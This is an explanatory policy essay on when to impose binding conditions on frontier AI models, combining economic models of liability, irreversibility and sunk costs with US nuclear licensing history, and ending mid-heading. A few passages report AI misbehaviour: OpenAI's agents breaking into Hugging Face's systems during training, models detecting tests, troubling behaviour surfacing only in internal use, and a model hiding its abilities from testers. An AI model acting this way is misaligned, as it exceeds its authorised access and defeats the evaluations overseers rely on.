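# When to impose binding conditions on frontier AI models: before training, before release or after

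## What a binding condition is and the stages at which it can apply

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The resources needed to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Frontier models power products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they can write software, answer graduate-level science questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities can help an attacker write malicious code or give a novice information about biological weapons. Developers still manage most of these risks voluntarily, though a few governments have begun to turn parts of that practice into law.

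A government can impose binding conditions on a developer before training, during training, while only the developer's own staff use the model, at release, or afterwards. Little is known about the model at the early stages. By the later ones, the developer has already spent the money to build it, and copies may have spread.

### What makes a condition binding

A binding condition is a requirement that a public authority can enforce by refusing permission, ordering a stop or imposing a penalty. A company can set itself the same requirement, but a public authority can't enforce it. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of a model called Astra because of its cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) traced the slowdown to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company wrote and can change, and quoted a White House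 official as saying that the company had told the administration voluntarily.

In a similar case, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of the model, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary framework". Anthropic had adopted a third version of that policy two months earlier. The company kept Mythos Preview from the general public solely on its own judgement, since the policy did not require the restriction, according to a footnote in the card.

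Reporting duties are a borderline case of a binding condition. An authority can punish a company that fails to report, but the duty does not restrict the reported activity. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), but a company that had filed its report could continue training.

Liability applies after someone has suffered harm and sued, when a court may order the developer to pay. The prospect of damages can make a developer more careful, but no authority has to approve anything beforehand. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, attributes much of the support for licences to this lack of prior approval, since some harms from advanced AI might be too severe to remedy afterwards.

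Binding conditions also differ in what they require. The bluntest is a prohibition, such as a ban on publishing a model that has failed a safety test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, comes close to this by proposing that release should depend on concrete, testable criteria and that a model should not be released if it cannot be made safe. A required safeguard leaves the activity lawful but specifies how the developer must carry it out. Smith's examples are training only in secure facilities, controlling which employees can access the model, and using hardware protections against its theft.

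A required test obliges the developer to find something out about its model, but it has little force unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad result. Smith proposes that licences require tests at regular intervals during training, again before deployment and continuously afterwards, though he concedes that the science behind such tests is at an early stage. A limit on access determines who may use a model and for what. Anthropic voluntarily limited Mythos Preview to cybersecurity work by organisations that maintain important software. A duty to be able to stop requires the developer to maintain a working way to halt a training run or shut off a model in use. OpenAI had such means in the summer of 2026 when, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused certain training for two weeks after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

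A government can enforce a condition at a different stage from the conduct it covers. Smith describes a licence that a developer would obtain once, before development begins, and keep only by meeting duties throughout. He also describes separate licences for each stage, under which Microsoft, for example, would be responsible for the data centre and OpenAI for training and later for deployment. A government could instead require a licence only for deployment and make it depend on how the developer had trained the model. But it could not then enforce a rule about security during training until deployment, when a thief might already have the model.

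### The life of a frontier model

A condition can apply once a developer has access to chips and a data centre but has not yet trained the model. Development needs a cluster of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own theirs, and many rent from companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon, so a condition at this stage can fall on the hardware's owner as well as on the developer. They have already spent money on buildings, chips or rental contracts, but most of these could be used equally well for another model. There is no model to test yet, but the developer has a plan that includes an estimate of how much computation training will take. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that this estimate is available before training, whereas a model's abilities generally can't be measured until afterwards. This is one attraction of compute thresholds, which impose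 legal duties above a stated amount of training computation. Their weakness is that computation is only a proxy for ability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

Developers also collect and filter their training data around this time and can remove material that contains dangerous knowledge. These choices matter more if developers intend to let anyone download the finished model, because they cannot revise the choices after release, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out.

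**The first training run.** A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. During training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This first run, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model, which is in practice a very large file of numbers. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

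The developer holds the model file, often on someone else's machines, and has now paid for a very large amount of computation. The model's abilities are only partly known. Developers can test snapshots saved during training, and Anthropic reports that early signs during the training of Mythos Preview already pointed to very strong general abilities. Such signs can justify extra caution, but they come from an unfinished model.

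**Further training.** Developers refine the base model by training it on selected examples or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as needing moderate computation and a lot of labour, with developers alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied. It also finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computation when the model is used. A condition that applied only to the first training run would therefore miss a growing part of what makes a model capable.

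At this point the developer may have several versions of the model. One is usually a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers use it to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. The developer knows far more about the model than it did after the first run, but gaps remain, partly because some models can now distinguish tests from real use.

**Internal use.** *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Employees may use the model to write code, check security or help build its successor. At this stage, only the developer has the weights, and it has paid for most or all of the training but earned nothing from customers.

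Developers also learn about a model by using it internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before partly restoring access. The Institute for Security and Technology notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic held a 24-hour review before wide internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards. Both cases suggest that testing before internal use cannot replace observation during it, and that some of the learning takes place while the model is already working on the company's systems.

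**Limited release.** Release begins when anyone outside the company first has access. In a limited release, the developer chooses the users, and it normally keeps the weights and lets partners use the model over a network. By this stage, the developer has its own test results, the record of internal use and sometimes outsiders' findings. Before the limited release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model to external testers, some of them government organisations.

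**General release.** Most people use a frontier model as a hosted model, through a website or their own software, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, change the filters around the model, or withdraw it. Spending continues after release because every answer takes computation. More also becomes known about the model, because a large public will try things that no tester thought of. Smith thinks many models will probably show new abilities and weaknesses after deployment.

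A developer can also publish a model's weights online, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. The developer then can't revoke access or monitor and moderate use, according to earlier work cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). The same paper says open-weight models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year, so the models being published are not far behind the frontier.

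**Later modification.** Released models keep changing. The developer of a hosted model can train it further or connect it to new sources of information without repeating the original training run. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, so *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) counts reuse after release as a separate stage of the model's life. The changes can cost a tiny fraction of what the original training did. Some researchers have tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model. Whoever makes the change holds the new version, and tests of the original may reveal little about it, particularly if the change removed the safeguards.

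### Where the order breaks down

In practice these stages overlap. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects examples from developers' own documents. In one, Anthropic states that it put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use throughout late-stage training, so employees were working with the model while its weights were still changing. A rule that requires a finished test before internal use would have to specify which snapshot must be tested.

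One set of weights can also yield more than one product. In June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying weights, according to their *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 went on general release with added filters that detect requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant filters lifted. A condition on the weights would treat the two alike, whereas a condition on the product could allow the release of one and block the other.

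A single product can also contain several models. ChatGPT combines several with a chat interface, content filters and web access, so testing any one model would not test the whole product that the public uses.

Developers often train the next version of a model while releasing the current one. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it announced plans to make Astra available soon. An authority with separate powers over training and release would have had to use both in the same week.

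### Three meanings of "before deployment"

Many proposals would require developers to act "before deployment", but legal texts define deployment differently. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. Some American bills define a deployer as someone who operates a system "for internal use" or for others. Several state laws and bills define deploying a system as using it for any purpose. The EU's AI Act distinguishes placing a product on the market from putting it into service, which can include supply for one's own use. Stix and colleagues conclude that most of these definitions could cover internal use. Their conclusion rests on the wording of the texts, however, and Pistillo, a co-author, still treats the question as open under the EU Act.

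In the broadest sense, deployment begins when people inside the company start using the model for real work. For Mythos Preview, that date was 24 February 2026. A condition that had to be met before internal use began would cover employees' use of the model, including its use to build later models. It would also apply to an early version of the model, before internal use had revealed any problems.

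If deployment means the first access by anyone outside the company, the deployment date becomes 7 April, when Anthropic announced the limited release. An examiner would then see a finished model and six weeks of experience with it inside the company, but the condition would not have covered those six weeks. Under the same definition, a condition on GPT-4 would not have covered the six months that OpenAI used it internally before release.

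Deployment can also mean only general release. A condition on deployment in this sense would protect the wider public and cover the publication of weights, but it would not cover internal use or access by chosen partners. It would not have applied to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic decided against a general release of that model.

Whichever meaning a legislature adopts, it still has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. The final text of a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed would have treated the result of further training a covered model as a new covered model if that training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

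## Why the timing matters: information, leverage and reversibility

An authority that waits to learn more about a model usually loses leverage over the developer and the chance to undo a mistake. Most of the arguments about this trade-off come from older work on cars, accidents, wilderness and company mergers, and they rest on assumptions that frontier AI only partly meets.

### Collingridge's dilemma

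The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of why timing matters in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, society can still change it cheaply but knows too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, people and businesses depend on the technology, and controlling it has become slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his description of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". If both premises hold, an authority rarely has the power to act and the knowledge to act well at the same time. One of Collingridge's examples was the car, whose makers could easily have changed the design in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution that followed.

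Dependence is only one reason control becomes harder. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe several others from Collingridge's work. Competition narrows the options that firms consider, and experts defend the technologies to which they are committed. Projects with long lead times, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure are also expensive to correct. Frontier AI developers compete hard and need a great deal of capital, so at least some of these reasons apply to them.

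Collingridge advised choosing options with a low "control cost", meaning the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because society then loses less money if the decision proves wrong. Following this advice, a developer unsure about a model would host it before publishing its weights, because the developer could still withdraw a hosted model.

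*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article covering some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, argues that the dilemma is too pessimistic as a general rule. A new technology can pose familiar risks. A regulator who has never seen an industrial process can still predict much of what its exhaust gases will do, because the chemistry is the same. The article also finds cases in which authorities managed risks well despite knowing little about them. In civil aviation, engineers built in several layers of protection, competent organisations ran the system, and almost nobody opposed strict control in principle. In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together in the laboratory) while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The article concedes that luck may explain why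 no disaster occurred in that case.

This objection covers only some of the risks of frontier AI. Theft of a model's weights is a computer-security problem that an authority can foresee before training begins. The finished model's abilities, and the uses people will find for them, are much harder to foresee. The article lists AI among the "weakly defined" technologies, whose risks vary so much that a rule can easily miss its target and developers can avoid it through small changes. The DNA pause also depended on public funding and a small, close-knit group of researchers, whereas private companies pay for most frontier training. Collingridge's argument is therefore a better reason to postpone conditions tailored to a model's abilities than to postpone general precautions such as security.

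### When liability is enough

An authority that knows less about the risks than the developer could leave safety decisions to the developer and rely on lawsuits afterwards. The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared this approach with setting safety rules in advance. He argued that a firm's better knowledge of the risk favours liability, while the chance that it could not pay for all the harm or would escape a lawsuit favours rules. The choice also depends on how much each system costs to run.

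Shavell (1983) had already put the comparison in mathematical form in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, P(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would cause harm h, the expected cost to society is x + P(x)h, and the best level of care minimises this sum. The firm, however, minimises x + P(x) × s × min(h, y), where s is the chance of a lawsuit and y is the value of its assets, because it pays only if someone sues and can't pay more than it has. If a firm with assets of $10 billion could cause $100 billion of harm and had an even chance of facing a lawsuit, it would choose its level of care as if the harm were $5 billion.

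Safety rules have a different flaw. The authority in the model can't see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets a single standard to suit the average firm. Safer firms then spend too much on care and more dangerous firms too little. Rules do better than liability if firms have few enough assets, are unlikely enough to be sued, or pose similar enough risks.

The best policy often combines rules with liability. Liability pushes the more dangerous firms beyond the minimum the rules require, so the regulator can set that minimum lower than it would with rules alone. If the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to have this effect, liability adds nothing to the rules.

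Liability could well be weak for frontier AI. Shavell (1986) observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that firms, like individuals, can face judgments larger than their assets and insurance. A model that helped someone start an epidemic might do more harm than any developer could pay for, and the victims might struggle to prove which model the attacker had used.

But weak liability does not guarantee good rules. The authority in Shavell's model calculates the standard from the distribution of risk across firms, which it knows even though it can't tell how risky any particular firm is. Nobody has comparable knowledge about frontier models, so a standard could be too strict or too lax for every developer at once. Shavell's model also treats all rules that apply before an accident alike, so it gives a reason to act before harm occurs but can't help a government choose between setting conditions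 before training and before release.

Other economists defend early standards because liability may be too strong. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that innovators may abandon work that benefits society more than it benefits them, for fear of lawsuits. They propose that an authority gather some information beforehand, set safety standards, and let compliance reduce or remove later liability. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, agree that liability should be reduced or removed where an activity has large benefits for others. Where those benefits are small, they would keep liability to discourage excessive experimentation.

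### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyses the choice between developing a piece of wilderness now and leaving it for later. It assumes that the benefits of preserving the land are uncertain, that development is irreversible, and that better information will arrive with time. Preservation therefore has an additional value, because an owner who waits can still decide whether to develop the land after learning more. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

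The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a safe model now brings a benefit of 10, publishing a dangerous one does harm of 50, and one model in ten is dangerous. Immediate publication is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Now suppose that waiting a year would lower the benefit to 9 but reveal whether the model was dangerous. The developer would publish only a safe model, for an average of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Waiting is better, even though immediate publication would do more good than harm on average.

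All of this depends on learning something during the year. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. But developers learn some things about a frontier model only by using it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both found troubling behaviour after internal use had begun. If the model went unused for a year and nobody learned anything, the average value of publishing it would fall from 4 to 3.1. Waiting makes sense if the developer spends the year testing the model or hosting it for a small group, since both produce information without the irreversible step of publishing it.

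Early rules can have irreversible costs of their own. The OECD gives the example of spending on equipment that has only one use. If a rule made every developer build a specialised facility, and the danger then turned out to be small, the developers could not recover the money. In that case, the value of waiting would count against the early rule.

Someone also has to look for information about harms, and a developer may prefer not to. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. The regulator can use fines, bans and its own investigations, but only once the product is on the market. In the model, if those powers lead the regulator to make the decisions that are best for society after release, the firm doesn't investigate at all.

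The reason depends on how much harm the regulator expects. If it expects moderate harm, it allows a product whose harm is unknown, so finding evidence of harm can only get the firm fined. If it expects great harm, it bans a product whose harm is unknown but imposes the maximum fine once the harm is known, so the firm makes no profit either way. Within the model, the regulator can restore the incentive to look for harm only by making worse decisions later, for example by limiting its fines. A legal duty to test before release would be a more direct remedy. However, the model covers products that firms can't easily change after discovering a harm, whereas developers can often change a hosted AI model.

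### Money already spent

By the time of release, the money a developer has spent on training is sunk, so no later decision can recover it. That spending is not itself a reason to allow the release, but it changes the comparison the authority has to make. Suppose a model costs 100 to train, will earn the developer 130 and will do harm of 50 to other people. Society loses 20 if the project goes ahead, so an authority deciding before training should refuse. After training, the 100 is gone whatever happens, and release brings society a net gain of 80. The developer can therefore expect permission once it has trained the model.

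Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a regulator that must allow or block an activity before knowing whether it will benefit or harm society. If the activity goes ahead, its effect becomes known, and the regulator can order the firm to undo it at a cost of k. If the activity does harm of d per period and would continue for n more periods, the regulator should undo it only if nd is greater than k. If d is 5 and n is 10, the remaining harm is 50, so the regulator should leave the activity alone when undoing it would cost 60, even though it would have blocked the activity at the outset had it known about the harm. The US Supreme Court split over a similar worry about finished projects in a dispute over permits for nuclear reactors.

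In the model, assuming that the firm would otherwise go ahead, the regulator should block an activity early only if it expects more harm than good and k is above a certain threshold. If the activity is easy to undo, the regulator should allow it even if it expects harm on average, provided there is enough chance of a good outcome, because it will learn whether the activity is harmful and can then stop it if necessary. Greater uncertainty raises the threshold, because there is more to learn.

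This seems to contradict Arrow and Fisher, who found that uncertainty was a reason to wait. In their case, a landowner can learn while the land is undeveloped but can't restore it after development. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's case, nobody can learn from an activity until it starts, and the firm can usually undo it. A hosted model resembles the second case. Publishing a model's weights is as permanent as developing the land, but the developer can first learn from hosting the model.

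Firms can also raise the cost k themselves. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a firm with control over this cost will make its activity harder to undo than is best for society. Their example is Facebook, which bought WhatsApp with regulators' approval and later began integrating the two systems, so that a break-up would cost more. An AI developer could build a model into services that hospitals or government departments rely on. Publishing the weights would go further, because no order could then undo the release. Developers also have other reasons to publish, but an authority that expects any of these moves has a reason to act before they happen.

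Investors face the opposite danger, which economists call hold-up. Once a firm has spent money it can't recover, a government can impose harsher terms, and the firm may have to accept them because it would lose more by walking away. Firms that foresee this invest less. They may also wait until the rules are settled, because waiting has option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares this kind of option value with the kind found in environmental economics.

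In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the threat that a regulator will later reverse its approval can deter a firm from an activity that would be both profitable and good for society on average. The regulator could promise not to reopen the approval, or compensate the firm if it reverses it. It could also commit to a more lenient standard for later reviews, but outsiders would struggle to verify that standard because review decisions usually rest on judgement.

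The case for these promises is weaker where an activity mainly threatens other people. In the model, later review deters a worthwhile project only if society stands to gain more from it than the firm does. A developer that collects the profits while others bear the risks doesn't meet this condition, although one whose AI system speeds up medical research for everyone might. The threat of review can also improve a firm's behaviour. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that WhatsApp's limits on forwarding messages, which reduced misinformation, may have been meant to win policymakers' goodwill.

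Regulators can also lean against approving finished projects. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator whose decisions outsiders will later judge with hindsight. The regulator limits or delays approval even when she isn't waiting for new information. A release check could therefore be too strict if officials fear blame for a disaster, or too lenient if they fear blame for wasting an investment.

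How much this matters depends on how much of the developer's spending is sunk. Money spent on computation for training is sunk, but money spent on reusable chips is not. If the authority announced the terms of a release check before the developer paid for training, the developer would have less reason to fear hold-up. But the authority would then have to write the terms while it knew little about the model, which is Collingridge's problem again.

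### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers can show how the best stage for imposing conditions depends on when harm arises and whether anyone can reverse a release. One model in ten is dangerous (p = 0.1), and a dangerous model does harm of 100 (H) if nobody intervenes, so the average loss per model without conditions is 10. A share q of the harm arises before release, for example because a thief takes the weights or the model causes damage inside the company.

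An early safeguard applies to every model, because nobody yet knows which ones are dangerous. It costs 2 per model and cuts harm at all stages by 60%. The average loss is 2 + p × 0.4 × H = 6, whatever the value of q.

A release check catches 80% of dangerous models and prevents all the harm they would have done after release. It also delays 10% of safe models, and each delay causes a loss of 3. Nine models in ten are safe, so these delays add 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.27 to the average loss, which is p[q + (1 − q) × 0.2]H + 0.27.

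Recall starts after 20% of the post-release harm has occurred and prevents a share r of the rest, where r is 1 for a hosted model that the developer can withdraw completely and 0 for open weights. The average loss is p[q + (1 − q)(1 − 0.8r)]H.

| Condition | Average loss if q = 0.1 | Average loss if q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Early safeguard | 6 | 6 |
| Release check | 3.07 | 7.07 |
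| Recall of a hosted model (r = 1) | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| Recall of open weights (r = 0) | 10 | 10 |
| Early safeguard and release check | 3.39 | 4.99 |

When only a tenth of the harm arises before release, the later conditions do better than the early safeguard because most of the harm is still preventable. Recall of a hosted model does slightly better than the release check because both leave a fifth of the post-release harm, but recall doesn't delay any safe models. If recall stopped only 90% of the remaining harm, however, its loss would rise to 3.52 and the release check would do better.

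Recalling a model with open weights prevents no harm, so the loss is the same as with no condition. The release check still works because it happens before anyone can download the model. Its loss is 3.07 whether the developer plans to host the model or publish the weights, and when q = 0.1 it is the best option in the table for open-weight models.

Raising q to 0.6 changes the ranking, because more than half of the harm then occurs before a release check or recall can begin. Even a perfect release check that delayed no safe models would leave a loss of 6, the same as the early safeguard. The early safeguard is better than the example's imperfect check once q passes about 0.47, and better than recall of a hosted model once q passes 0.5.

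The value of combining conditions also depends on q. When q is 0.1, the release check alone leaves harm of 2.8 on average. Adding the early safeguard would prevent 60% of that, or 1.68, but would itself add 2 to the loss, so it isn't worthwhile. When q is 0.6, the release check leaves harm of 6.8, and the safeguard prevents 4.08 of it while still adding only 2. The total loss with both conditions is then 4.99, the lowest of any option in the table. For a hosted model, the authority could instead combine the release check with recall, which would deal with dangerous models that the check missed. At q = 0.1, this would reduce the loss to 1.63.

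The calculation assumes that the authority knows p, q, H and r. In practice it would have to estimate them, and before training it would have little evidence. The calculation also uses averages, so it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 as equivalent to a certain loss of 10. A government might reasonably do more to avoid the risk of the larger loss, particularly if society could not recover from it. The example also assumes that harm after release builds up gradually. If a single attack did all the damage at once, recall would come too late even for a hosted model.

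The example also assumes that the early safeguard and the release check fail independently. A model that could hide its abilities from testers might defeat both. The example leaves out the benefits of using a model and anything the developer learns from internal use, which could make the release check more accurate.

People in the example don't react to the rules, either. Real investors might hold back, and developers might search less hard for dangers if finding one would bring a fine. A developer may be able to withdraw a hosted model within minutes, but the authority might hesitate to order that once hospitals or businesses depended on the model. The effective value of r would then be well below 1.

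## Permits for nuclear plants and other fixed sites

American nuclear regulators have timed their conditions in two ways. Under the older approach, a company can start building a reactor while parts of the design are still unsettled, and the regulator makes the full safety decision only when the reactor is finished. Under the newer one, the regulator decides almost everything before construction and later checks whether the company built what it had promised. Air-pollution law also requires a permit before construction, and in 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reopened an old dispute about how much a company may build while it waits for one.

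### Build first, then ask to operate

The older route is in Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations and follows the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961) describes the process. A company first applies for a construction permit. If it can't yet supply all the technical information, it must list what is missing, explain why and estimate when it will be available. The regulator (then the Atomic Energy Commission, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC) can issue a provisional permit if it has enough information for "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of the general type proposed can run at that location without undue risk to the public.

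The company then builds the reactor, updates its application and applies for an operating licence. The regulator now has to make a firmer finding, that operating this particular reactor, as finally designed, will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". An advisory committee of reactor experts investigates and reports publicly, and opponents can argue their case at a hearing. Under the rules of the time, the operator of a licensed reactor then had to raise it to full power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

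The 1961 case concerned an experimental reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Power Reactor Development Company applied to build it in January 1956. The Commission issued a provisional permit that August, although its advisory committee had been noncommittal at best about whether the reactor would be safe to operate. Three trade unions objected, arguing that the Commission had to make the full safety finding before construction, and an appeals court agreed.

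The Supreme Court reversed that decision and allowed the Commission to postpone the full finding. The regulation distinguished a tentative finding about a general type of reactor from a definite one about a final design. The Court also thought the Commission had a good practical reason for the distinction, because reactor technology was changing quickly and engineers might solve some problems during construction. Congress had heard about the procedure many times and had never changed it.

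The unions feared that the Commission would find it hard to refuse a licence once the company had spent heavily on the plant. The Court answered that the Commission had no authority to consider the investment. The company knew it was building at its own risk and might never get a licence, and the Court would not assume that the Commission would exceed its powers.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, dissented. He read the Act as requiring the safety finding before construction, and he pointed out that the Commission had admitted it did not yet know whether such a reactor could operate without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, the momentum would favor the company over the public. He attributed this partly to the wish to rescue the investment, but added that "no agency wants to be the architect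 of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Humphrey had raised the same worry when Congress debated the Act in 1954.

The majority described what the Commission was allowed to do and Douglas predicted what it would do, so both could be right. The legal standard does offer some safeguard, however. In the earlier example of sunk training costs, an authority that compared all benefits with all harms would refuse a project at the outset but allow the finished model. The nuclear standard rules out that reasoning, at least in principle, because a reactor that doesn't provide adequate protection fails whatever it cost. How much this helps depends on how much judgement is involved in deciding what counts as "adequate".

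The Commission licensed the Lake Erie reactor, known as Fermi 1, in 1963. Three years later a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but there was no dangerous release of radiation. The accident can't show whether the money already spent influenced the licensing decision.

### Shoreham and the dissent

The Shoreham plant on Long Island is a better test of Douglas's prediction, because it was finished but never went into commercial service. The Long Island Lighting Company received a construction permit in 1973 and had largely completed the plant by the mid-1980s. The plant eventually cost about $6 billion, many times the first estimate.

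The rules changed while the Shoreham plant was under construction. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC required a workable emergency plan for the area around each plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, where Shoreham was located, concluded that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in the planning. New York State supported the county. The plant's owner ran the reactor at low power in tests, but in 1989 it agreed to hand the plant over to the state, which had it dismantled.

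The Shoreham reactor was finished but never went into commercial operation. This doesn't contradict Douglas, because he was writing about the licensing agency, and the NRC did not block the plant. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that it could accept a company's own emergency plan where local governments refused to cooperate. In April 1989 it granted Shoreham a full-power licence, after the company had already agreed to abandon the plant. The NRC may simply have judged the emergency plan adequate, so the licence doesn't prove that the money already spent influenced its decision. Still, the opposition that stopped Shoreham came from governments that had not issued its construction permit.

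Shoreham also shows how expensive a late refusal can be. Long Island's electricity customers paid for much of a plant that never supplied them commercially. The deciding objection was about geography. The island's shape, roads and population were all known in 1973, so an authority could have required an agreed evacuation plan before construction began. Leaving that question until the end was harder to justify than postponing a decision on design details.

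### Fixing the criteria before construction

Companies also objected to Part 50. At the 1954 hearings, industry witnesses told Congress it was unfair to let a firm spend large sums on a reactor and then deny it the right to operate. One witness represented the group that later became the Power Reactor Development Company. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Congress left the bill unchanged, and the industry tried again without success the next year.

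The NRC created a second route, Part 52, in 1989. Many companies had started building before their designs were complete, and late design changes and disputes at the operating stage had added years to some projects. The NRC wanted to settle safety questions while changes were still cheap, encourage standard designs and give investors more certainty. Congress confirmed the approach in the Energy Policy Act of 1992.

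Under Part 52, a company can obtain a combined licence, which authorises construction and, subject to a final check, operation. The company can also use a site or standard design that the NRC has already approved separately. The licence lists inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each item states how the company must check part of the finished plant and what result it must get. For a cooling pump, for example, the licence could require a test under operating pressure and a minimum flow rate.

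The final check follows a timetable counted back from the day the company plans to load nuclear fuel:

1. At least 270 days before loading, the company tells the NRC the planned date.
2. If some criteria are still unmet 225 days before loading, the company has to explain how it will complete the work, according to the NRC's *Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria (ITAAC)*. The public can use this notice to decide whether to ask for a hearing.
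3. At least 180 days before loading, the NRC publishes a notice of intended operation. The text of the rule on FindLaw gives anyone whose interests may be affected 60 days to request a hearing on whether the plant meets, or will meet, the criteria.
4. The NRC decides whether all the criteria are met. This happens only when construction is complete, as a notice in the Federal Register (2012) explains, and the company can't load fuel until the NRC has made the finding.

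If the company later learns something that materially undermines a test it has reported as complete, it must tell the NRC and show that the plant still meets the criterion.

Under Part 50, the regulator finally decides whether the finished reactor is safe enough to run, which leaves plenty of room for argument and pressure. Part 52 narrows that decision mostly to whether the plant meets the criteria in its licence, such as a pump's flow rate. This protects the company against new demands after it has spent its money. It may also protect the public against the momentum that worried Douglas, because an official would find it harder to excuse a failed test than to relax a general judgement about safety. But if the criteria don't cover a danger, a plant could pass every test and still be unsafe, and the NRC would have to use its other powers to deal with it.

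Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first reactors to go through the whole process.

| Step | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined licence | February 2012 | February 2012 |
| NRC finding that all criteria are met | August 2022 | July 2023 |
| Start of fuel loading | October 2022 | August 2023 |
| Commercial operation | July 2023 | April 2024 |

The final check did not reopen the review of the whole design, and the company could load fuel within weeks or a few months of the finding. Vogtle still ran about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, largely because of incomplete engineering, construction problems and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, the reactor's designer. Part 52 can remove some of the uncertainty about permission, but it doesn't make the plant easier to build. Because Vogtle eventually met its criteria, it doesn't show what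 the NRC would do with a finished plant that failed them.

The government has since tried to speed up both routes. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, told the NRC to set a deadline of no more than 18 months for deciding an application to build and operate a new reactor, and to complete the necessary rules by November 2026. The order enforces its deadlines by capping the fees the NRC can charge. If the NRC is late, the applicant does not receive a licence automatically, and the decision stays with the NRC.

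### How much a company may build before an air permit

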